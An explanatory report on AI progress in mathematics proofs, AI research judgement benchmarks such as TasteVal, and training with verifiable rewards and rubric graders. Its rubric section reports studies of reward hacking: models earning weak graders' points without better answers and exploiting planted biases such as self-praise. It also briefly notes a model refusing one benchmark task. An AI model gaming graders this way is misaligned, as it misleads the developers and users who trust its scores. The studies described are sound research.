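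Anthropic credits its proof of VP ≠ VNP to an internal Claude model, which also wrote the 70-page paper. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the proof passed three independent checkers, but found no documented review by human mathematicians. Anthropic warned in its documentation that no mathematician had checked the proof, and that Lean can't confirm whether the formal statement captures everything in the paper. Tom Gur, a specialist at Cambridge, told РБК-Україна (*Прорив після 47 років пошуків*) that the progress was unprecedented. This was a first reaction, and the result was still only a claim at the end of November.

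### First Proof: the same problems for every system

Companies can choose which successes to announce. First Proof, a project by research mathematicians, avoids this by giving every system the same ten problems and publishing every result. The problems come from the mathematicians' unpublished work. Each has a solution that nobody has put online, so a model can't have seen it in training.

Eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, began First Proof with an informal round of ten problems in February. Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that each problem had a proof of about five pages or less. Public models produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI tried an internal model and claimed five correct solutions, later six, though mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one. People helped run that attempt, and First Proof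 didn't grade it.

Anonymous specialists formally graded the June round. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* reports that the four systems still got facts about the literature wrong, even when told to check their references.

| Round | System | Who judged the answers | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink | Experts | 2 |
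| February | Internal OpenAI model | OpenAI, with advice from experts | 5 to 6 claimed |
| June | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro | Anonymous specialists | 5 |
| June | ProofCouncil | Anonymous specialists | 7 |
| October | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | About 30 specialists | 7 |
| October | ProofCouncil | About 30 specialists | 9 |

The June scores can be worked out from the October results, where First Proof (2026) reports that both entrants gained two problems. Howlett (2026) put the best score at six or seven at the time, in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

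In October each system had 24 hours, one attempt and no human input. The solutions known to the organisers were up to 12 pages long. Reviewers didn't know which system had written an answer, and wrong answers lost points, so bluffing no longer helped. An academic team built ProofCouncil, which calls several models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google many times and checks their work. It cost $1,888 for the ten problems, or about $210 per correct answer, while Astra alone cost $36, or about $5 per correct answer. A system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, made major errors in every answer.

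Each round had only ten problems, so a gain of two could be luck. ProofCouncil's true success rate on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. The rise from two problems solved to nine in eight months is too large to be luck, though the models, their budgets and the problems all changed.

First Proof and the open problems are biased in opposite directions. Open problems are ones that people have failed to solve, so any success counts in AI's favour. First Proof uses only problems that people have solved, so AI can at best equal them. Astra failed on three of these ten, although every problem was solved by at least one system. Together, the results support the claim that the strongest systems prove some things that the best mathematicians can't, across more fields than any person could cover, but they don't show that AI can prove everything that leading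 mathematicians can. Like Agents' Last Exam, First Proof has no human score under the same conditions, and a top mathematician with only 24 hours might well have solved fewer of the problems than Astra did.

### Is the rest of mathematics still human work?

Many mathematicians reply that proving theorems is not the most important part of their job. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, argues this from his own research. He regards one theorem in an old preprint as his second-best result, though its proof was easy. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it simple to state. First Proof's founders likewise wrote that most of the important parts of research are working out what the question is and building a framework for answering it.

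So far people have mostly chosen the problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 of them, and Alpöge picked both the Riemann Hypothesis and the first approach to try. But choosing a famous problem takes no special judgement, and compiling a list of 4,000 requires little selection. Bessis describes a different skill, which is asking a good question that nobody has asked before. Brown said in August that Astra wasn't posing interesting new conjectures, and none of the results since then tests whether AI can pose them. Defector adds that people find new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so solving the old ones quickly could leave fewer good questions.

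The evidence on building theory is less favourable to people. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said in March that mathematicians valued the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*) that OpenAI's October step towards the hypothesis combined many ideas that people had already toyed with, but his first impression of the full proof was that it used something completely different. Root.cz reports that several of the November results in computer science share a framework based on the geometry of tensors. If mathematicians find that framework useful for problems of their own, AI will have done some of the work that Brown thought was missing in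 August.

People's clearest advantage is in explaining results. In October, First Proof's reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for their writing. Alpöge released the Riemann proof before he could explain it. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports a similar objection from Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, that mathematics is about why something is true and the proof doesn't explain this.

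This advantage may not last. ProofCouncil, which used Astra as its base model, raised the number of adequately cited solutions from four to seven, so some of the weakness comes from how people run the models. Tao used GPT-5.6 to understand the Jacobian counterexample. A proof that is unreadable at first can also become readable, and Defector reports that Fields medallists are starting to understand Alpöge's.

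Mathematicians who follow AI closely have had to revise their expectations quickly. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Litt lost an even-odds bet on whether anyone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. Tao had suggested 2050 for a proof 35 days before the announcement. In September, Aaronson already doubted that anyone would need him to prove another theorem. After the November results, he said he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. P ≠ NP is the best-known open problem in his field and a harder relative of Valiant's conjecture.

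Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, predicted in 2000 that computers would bring a short golden age in which they did the routine work. GPT-5.6 Pro has since twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. He was glad to have the answers, but he fears that fewer people will spend years becoming experts, and that the literature could grow enormously without any community really understanding it. More than 3,000 mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which calls for openness about the use of AI and for people to remain responsible for mathematical results. Gowers broadly supports it but hasn't signed.

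## Do AI systems choose and interpret experiments as well as leading AI researchers?

AI agents can now do most of the programming in AI research, so people who doubt that they will replace researchers tend to argue that agents lack judgement. Researchers often call this judgement "taste". It includes picking a problem worth solving, designing experiments and working out what the results mean. The best AI systems now do slightly better than experienced researchers on problems that people have picked and a program can score. Agents have done badly on open questions with no score, and there is hardly any evidence on whether they can pick a good problem.

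### How TasteVal separates judgement from programming

A researcher with good ideas can still fail because of a bug, so *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) keeps programming out of its comparison of models and people by splitting the work between two roles. The Researcher, a model or a person, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the results without interpreting them or suggesting what to try next. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder doesn't know whether a person or a model sent the request.

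Jaffe and Sherburn keep the benchmark's eight tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published one task that they had left out. In it, the Researcher gets about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of raw web text in nine languages, including spam, menus and cookie notices, and has to choose 500 million tokens for training a small language model. The score depends on how well the trained model predicts clean text. There is over 100 times as much Chinese text as Zulu, but each language counts equally toward the score, so the Researcher has to decide how strictly to filter the pages and how often to repeat the few Zulu ones.

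Each attempt is limited to 120 hours in total and 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) used to train AI models. After each experiment that produces a solution, the Researcher sees a practice score. The final score comes from data that the Researcher never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience related to their tasks, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became that task's standard. Each of the 20 models attempted every task six times.

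### What the compute multiplier measures

The main result is a ratio:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach it.

If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2x. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores.

They also compare the final scores directly, regardless of how much computing time each side used. A score of 0 matches a deliberately naive solution, and 1 matches the best expert's result.

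| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to the expert's (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best expert attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
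| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the experts on both measures. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can be many times higher on one task than on another. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but limiting the comparison to the other seven hardly changes its result.

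An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay of $119 an hour. A laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 30 times for the price of one expert attempt and keep the best result, which would probably increase the model's lead over experts.

### Why two measures of the same runs disagree

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Their final score relative to the experts has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023 and has not clearly accelerated.

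Both trends can be right because progress on a task slows down. The first few experiments usually bring large gains and later ones bring small gains, so near the top a slightly better score can take many more hours. Suppose the expert's score after t hours is

(t / 40)^0.16.

A researcher who is twice as efficient as the expert achieves in 40 hours what the expert would achieve in 80, scoring 2^0.16, or 1.12. Doubling the compute multiplier therefore raises the final score by only 12 per cent. A multiplier of 2.3 gives a final score of 1.14, the same as Opus 5.5's.

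The models' results show this flattening. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about ninefold and the final score about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold but the score only 1.6-fold. The first set of gains took two and a half years and the second less than a year, so the multiplier grew faster in the second period, but the final score didn't clearly do so.

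The compute multiplier matters more to a laboratory that is short of chips, because it measures how much faster the same hardware would produce a given result. The final score matters more to someone who wants the best possible solution and can wait, and Opus 5.5's lead on that score is modest. The 2.3x figure is also partly indirect. Once a model passes the expert's best score, a direct comparison measures only how soon it did so, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the result. When they instead compared every model directly with the experts, the recent doubling time stayed close to three months.

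### How good the experts were, and what they did better

The experts made 24 attempts at eight tasks, so the standard is on average the best of three attempts, or about the 75th percentile of these experts. They were a strong group, but Jaffe and Sherburn didn't choose them for being among the world's best AI researchers. The benchmark is therefore evidence that AI has passed good specialists at this kind of work, but not that it has passed the field's leaders.

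The experts also had to get used to an unfamiliar way of working. An AI monitor rejected about 6 of the 49 experiments they proposed in a typical attempt, mostly because the descriptions lacked details, while it rejected about one in 45 of Opus 5.5's. Rejected experiments used no GPU time, and rejections became much rarer as the experts gained practice. On the other hand, comparing each model's average with the best human attempt favours the experts.

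The tasks suit AI because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and the practice score reliably predicts the final one. In frontier research, people often have to work out how to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and practice scores on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts might also have done worse without the scores.

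People still had an advantage in interpreting results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varied from one run to the next, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a lucky result for a real improvement. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. Random variation made some error unavoidable. The best models' errors were about halfway between that minimum and the errors from guessing that each score would match the previous one. No experts made the same predictions, so it is unclear whether models or experts predict results better.

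TasteVal can't show whether people are more original than AI, because neither the experts nor the models produced a truly new idea. An AI model classified 540 of the models' final solutions and found no major component that was missing from the published literature. The same was true of the experts' solutions, 72 per cent of which combined existing methods.

### Open questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions instead of a score to improve. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data given to a model for tables. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper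 on each question, with $3,000 for model use and more for GPUs. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers.

Except for one software fault that the team repaired, the agents did all the engineering, including fixing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started well, with ideas much like the authors' own, but gave up on most of them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

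The agents also failed to use good advice. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the authors later criticised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with better experiments.

Opus 4.8, the model behind these rejected papers, roughly matched the best expert's final score on TasteVal. It seems to have done better there because TasteVal's Researcher can use the score to learn whether an approach is working. On an open question, the agent has to decide for itself what would count as a good answer and when to abandon an approach, and Opus 4.8 did this badly.

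Two papers are a very small sample, though. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already spent months answering the same questions in their own way. No human researchers tried to answer the questions in six days for comparison. The study's core team is also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, but TasteVal's designers had help from people with a different outlook, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose assumptions imply about a 50% chance that AI will surpass people at nearly everything by mid-2030.

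Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. The agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding real data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced a weak paper. Newer models might do better, since Opus 5.5's compute multiplier on TasteVal is nearly three times that of Opus 4.8. The team plans to test stronger models.

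### Anthropic's automated researchers

Agents do much better when they can test many ideas against a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and flattery. Five agents based on Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for correcting seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours to develop them.

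The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

But the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and then improve them. There were also only about four human ideas per problem, while the agents tried about 150 methods. Even if the human and AI ideas had the same average quality and spread, the best of 150 would typically be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the best of four. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities, though a second attempt might have fixed this. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

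Another part of the study is more informative about judgement. The team started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets of runs did about equally well, so starting from a researcher's idea gave no measurable advantage. However, the agents given an idea were free to abandon it, and all the agents could read the same survey of published methods.

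An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, similarly reports that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. That was also a well-specified problem on which agents could measure their progress.

### What the laboratories report about their own research

The companies have much more experience using AI in research than these studies cover, but they choose what to publish. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities.

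In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic described its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August 2026. Anthropic reported this figure itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that people's capacity to review the code has become the bottleneck. Writing most of the code is different from deciding what the code should test. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that its systems can't yet design and develop their own successors without people.

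METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People remained in control and mainly used AI as a research assistant.

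Employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Progress may have sped up much less because AI helps with only part of the work. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times as fast. With half the work going 12 times as fast, the total speed-up is only 1.85. The employees may also have overestimated their gains. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

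Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this decision in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

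METR and Anthropic disagree about how close AI is to choosing and interpreting experiments as well as leading AI researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that almost all evidence on the subject comes from what companies choose to release.

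### Who chooses the problem

In all these experiments, people chose the problem. TasteVal's designers wrote the tasks, Kirgis' team took its questions from human researchers, and Chen's team decided which behaviours to correct and how to measure them. The studies therefore test how well AI systems pursue a goal they are given, but not whether they would have noticed that it was worth pursuing. The systems did much better when the goal came with a score.

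Jaffe and Sherburn describe other tests that come closer. In these, models rank finished papers, propose ideas that are compared with later influential work, or judge research proposals and are scored against experts' preferences. But agreeing with experts doesn't show that a model can find an important problem they have overlooked. Comparing ideas with later work could show this, but the value of a new line of research may take years to become clear, and if the test uses past research, the model's training data may show which ideas succeeded.

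This gap affects forecasts of how quickly AI could speed up its own development. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into one such forecast, they had to assume that AI is improving as quickly at choosing problems as at designing experiments. If its choice of problems improves more slowly, the forecast is too fast.

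## Does the way AlphaGo surpassed people carry over to knowledge work?

The agents in the AI research studies did best when they had a score to improve, and AlphaGo had one in every game. Mathematics and much of programming can be scored in a similar way, so AlphaGo's approach carries over to them fairly directly. In most other professional work, no program can check the result. Developers then train systems on ratings from experts or other AI models, and the systems can learn to get higher ratings without doing better work.

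### Which features of Go other work shares

Go has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. A program can play as many games against itself as its computing budget allows, and each game has a clear winner.

| Work | Fixed rules | Full information | Unlimited practice | Undisputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes, against itself | Yes |
| Formal proofs | Yes | Yes | Yes, given enough problems | Yes, for the statement as written |
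| Code | Yes for the language, no for what users want | Partly | Yes, where tests exist | Partly, since tests miss some faults |
| Forecasting | Yes for the scoring | No | No | Yes, but only after the event |
| Literature review | Partly | Partly, since some studies are unpublished | For single steps such as screening | Rarely for a whole review |
| Legal advice | Partly, since laws change and courts interpret them | No | No | Rarely |
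| Business strategy | No | No | No | No |

Full information may matter less than it appears to in the table. Programs have beaten leading professionals at poker, where players can't see each other's cards. But poker allows unlimited practice and gives a clear result, which are both harder to do without.

Forecasting, like Go, has clear results, but it offers far fewer chances to practise. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in a few days, while a forecaster may wait months for the answer to one question. Each answer also provides little information, because a well-judged forecast of 70 per cent will look wrong three times in ten. An AI system can practise on past events, but only if its designers keep later news from it.

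Most legal advice never reaches a court, and when it does, the outcome doesn't reliably show whether the argument was sound. A company that chooses a strategy never sees how the alternatives would have turned out.

Most jobs contain tasks that belong in different rows of the table. For example, a program can check whether a case cited in a legal memo exists, even if it can't check whether the advice is wise.

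### How training with verifiable rewards works

A verifiable reward is a training reward that a program can compute by checking the answer. For code, as *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) explains, the check consists of running the program or its unit tests. Training on a mathematics problem goes like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
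2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training software compares each solution's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that the word choices in above-average solutions become more probable and those in the others less probable.
5. The adjusted model tries the next problem.

A common version of this method, called GRPO, scores each solution as

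A = (r − m) / s,

where r is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight solutions are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so the right ones score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so it can find methods that no person has taught it.

If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight contains a right solution only 8 per cent of the time. AlphaGo avoided this by playing against itself, because an opponent of equal strength wins about half the games however strong the program becomes. But in mathematics, someone has to find problems of suitable difficulty.

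DeepMind's AlphaProof got around this by generating some of its own practice problems. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* describes how it learned by writing formal proofs that a program checked. For the hardest problems, it also practised on variants it had generated. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached a silver medallist's score, although it needed days of computing.

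Even a small amount of such training can help. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 5,000 mathematics problems, which took about three hours on eight graphics processors. Its accuracy on a standard set of competition problems rose from 71.6 to 79.8 per cent, mostly because it made fewer reasoning mistakes.

However, the check measures only part of what makes work good. A wrong argument can end in the right number, and a program can pass its tests but be hard to maintain. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which an agent's code worked but people still needed significant effort to fix its documentation, formatting and quality.

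### Rubrics and AI graders

Where no program can check the answer, developers have long used a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between answers to predict which ones they will prefer. A newer substitute is the rubric, a list of criteria for one particular question. An AI grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

(weights of desired features present + weights of faults avoided) / sum of all weights.

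Suppose the rubric for a legal memo gives 5 points for naming the right statute, 3 for stating the deadline and 2 for not inventing a case. A memo that names the right statute, omits the deadline and invents no cases earns 7 out of 10. Scoring each item separately gives more information than a single overall mark, but training rewards whatever the grader accepts.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far earning a grader's points differs from doing good work. They trained small open models to answer medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong AI grader awarding the points. Three frontier models then regraded the answers.

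With the weak grader, training scores rose sharply while the scores the frontier models gave soon levelled off. In medicine, all three frontier models rejected 39 per cent of the criteria that the weak grader newly marked as met early in training, and 65 per cent by the end. The weak grader gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, for points that an answer only implied, and for mentioning the right topic without making the required claim. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake, but only about a seventh as many.

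A strong grader solved only part of the problem. The frontier models preferred the trained medical model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

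The rubrics probably caused much of this. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9 per cent for avoiding errors and other faults. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead, so a model can earn points by adding more and more material. The evidence is limited because AI models made all these judgements and the team trained only once in each setting. Still, the same frontier models judged the same answers differently when they used the rubric.

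A grader's biases can do similar harm. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in an AI grader, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The model they trained learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. After training with the self-praise bonus, it scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without it and 42.8 before training. The model learned to exploit a bias sooner when the favoured feature was already common in good answers, and developers would presumably also find such a bias harder to notice. Polished writing can sway human graders too, as in the consultant experiment.

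One remedy researchers are working on is to grade the same answers with a second, stronger model during training. If one score rises while the other falls, that is a warning, because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a constant bias in either grader can't cause it. *Rubric Dropout* also leaves out some criteria at random at each step, which makes any single loophole less rewarding. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Another approach turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark, but someone still has to decide which option is best.

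### Do gains in mathematics and code transfer to other work?

If training on checkable tasks also made a model better at everything else, the lack of a check in law or strategy would matter much less. Experiments have found some transfer, but the amount depends on how the model learned and what the researchers measured.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains hadn't carried over to other domains. They then trained two copies of one model on the same mathematics questions, one by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning from the answers alone.

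Both copies became much better at mathematics. On four tests of other skills, such as conversation and following instructions, the imitator's average fell from 45.7 to 21.1, while the average of the copy trained by reinforcement learning rose to 53.2. Most of that rise came from one test of answering questions in a conversation, and the score for following instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's general behaviour less than imitation did, which may be why the model kept its other skills. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning preserves other skills better than imitation does, but that gains outside mathematics are limited.

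In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models trained on mathematics, code or both improved by 11.08 per cent on mathematics tasks and 5.82 per cent on code, but got 0.27 per cent worse on tasks that depend heavily on knowledge. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model that practised games did improve at algebra, by 21.8 per cent, but both are puzzles that a program can mark.

Yin's team ran a more informative experiment, in which they varied the training questions and the type of reward separately. The table gives the share of competition problems that the small model solved, and its win rates against other models' answers on two tests of open-ended conversation:

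| Training questions | Reward | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects | Answer check | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Open-ended requests | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics alone produced 45 per cent of the largest gain on AlpacaEval and 71 per cent of the largest gain on Arena-Hard. Some of that improvement may not reflect better judgement, because the starting model had little training in how to answer users. Adding more checkable questions doesn't seem to close the remaining gap, since a similar model trained on 46 times as many scored only 30.3 per cent on AlpacaEval and 65.0 per cent on Arena-Hard.

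Transfer in the other direction was much stronger. The model trained on open-ended requests did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics, even though its training included no correct answers.

An AI judge decided who won the conversations, so the judge and the reward model may both favor answers that people wouldn't. Longer answers and heavier formatting don't explain the gap, which persisted on Arena-Hard after Yin and colleagues corrected for both. Their main models were very small, and writing a pleasant chat answer is very different from writing a sound legal opinion.

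### The dispute over AlphaGo's route

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, believes its approach will take AI much further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience instead of human data. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they divide recent AI into three eras: simulation, which includes AlphaGo; human data, which began with GPT-3; and experience, which began with AlphaProof.

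Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) describes Silver as one of the most dogmatic proponents of reinforcement learning, who argued that only this method could take AI beyond human knowledge. He has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, whose investors include Sovereign AI (2026), a British state fund.

There is a strong argument for his view. A system that learns from human opinions can't easily learn to do something better than its graders can recognise, such as AlphaGo's move 37. Learning from real outcomes avoids this limit, because an agent could learn from whether a patient recovered, a customer returned or a forecast came true, even if no expert had approved of its method.

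But such outcomes take a long time to appear and depend on much besides the agent's work. An agent that learns from patients also can't make millions of mistakes while it learns, as AlphaGo Zero could. Learning in a simulation avoids harming people, but it only helps if the simulation represents people, markets or courts accurately, and nobody can simulate a courtroom as exactly as a game of Go.

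Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that many tasks leave as much room to outperform people as chess did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that trained people are already close to the limit in fields such as predicting elections, because chance causes most of the remaining error. The forecasting results fit this view so far, since AI has matched superforecasters but not clearly surpassed them. The view fits other fields less well, since Mercor's accountants and the researchers who screened studies made many avoidable errors and AI systems made far fewer.

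Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks perform well on cases similar to their training examples but are unreliable on others. The 2026 proofs of long-open problems are hard to reconcile with a strict version of this claim, because there was no existing proof to imitate. But mathematics has the best automatic checks of any field, so these proofs don't show whether the same ability extends to unfamiliar legal or strategic problems.

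Bengio and colleagues report that experts advising governments also disagree about whether gains in reasoning will generalise beyond mathematics and programming, and note that most of the evidence comes from those two domains. Their report is from February 2026, and parts of it are already outdated, such as its statement that most experts agreed AI couldn't solve mathematics problems that need novel insight.

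AI has also improved since then at producing professional documents and at forecasting, but this isn't good evidence for transfer because outsiders mostly don't know how the companies trained their models. A better score in law, for example, could come from practice in mathematics, from rubrics that lawyers wrote, or from a larger model.

### Why capability is uneven

These differences in training probably explain much of the jagged frontier. A theorem that people find hard can be easier to train for than a simpler office task, because a model can practise proving it thousands of times with a reliable check, while the office task may offer neither practice nor a check.

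Gaps in the data have a similar effect. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia. The internet contains much less text about Ethiopia, so models could do worse on those questions even if they were no harder.

Long tasks are another cause, because an agent has to notice and fix its own mistakes. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and one uncorrected error ruins the result, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. The report describes a pop-up advertisement that derails an entire task. Such examples come from 2025 or earlier and newer agents may handle them, but small gains in reliability still make a large difference on long tasks. With a success rate of 99.9 per cent per step, the whole task would succeed 90 per cent of the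 time.

### What happened in Go after 2016

People haven't caught up with Go programs in the ten years since Lee Sedol's defeat. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo, the strongest current program, by two games to one, but only with a two-stone handicap in his favour. IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) puts his advantage at the start of the last game at about 18.5 points, with a 99 per cent chance of winning. He lost the first game from a position that also looked 99 per cent safe, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Before the match, he said it was impossible to beat AI in an even game.

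Superhuman Go programs have lost to unusual play that a good human player could easily handle, which suggests that a program can be very strong on average and still have blind spots.

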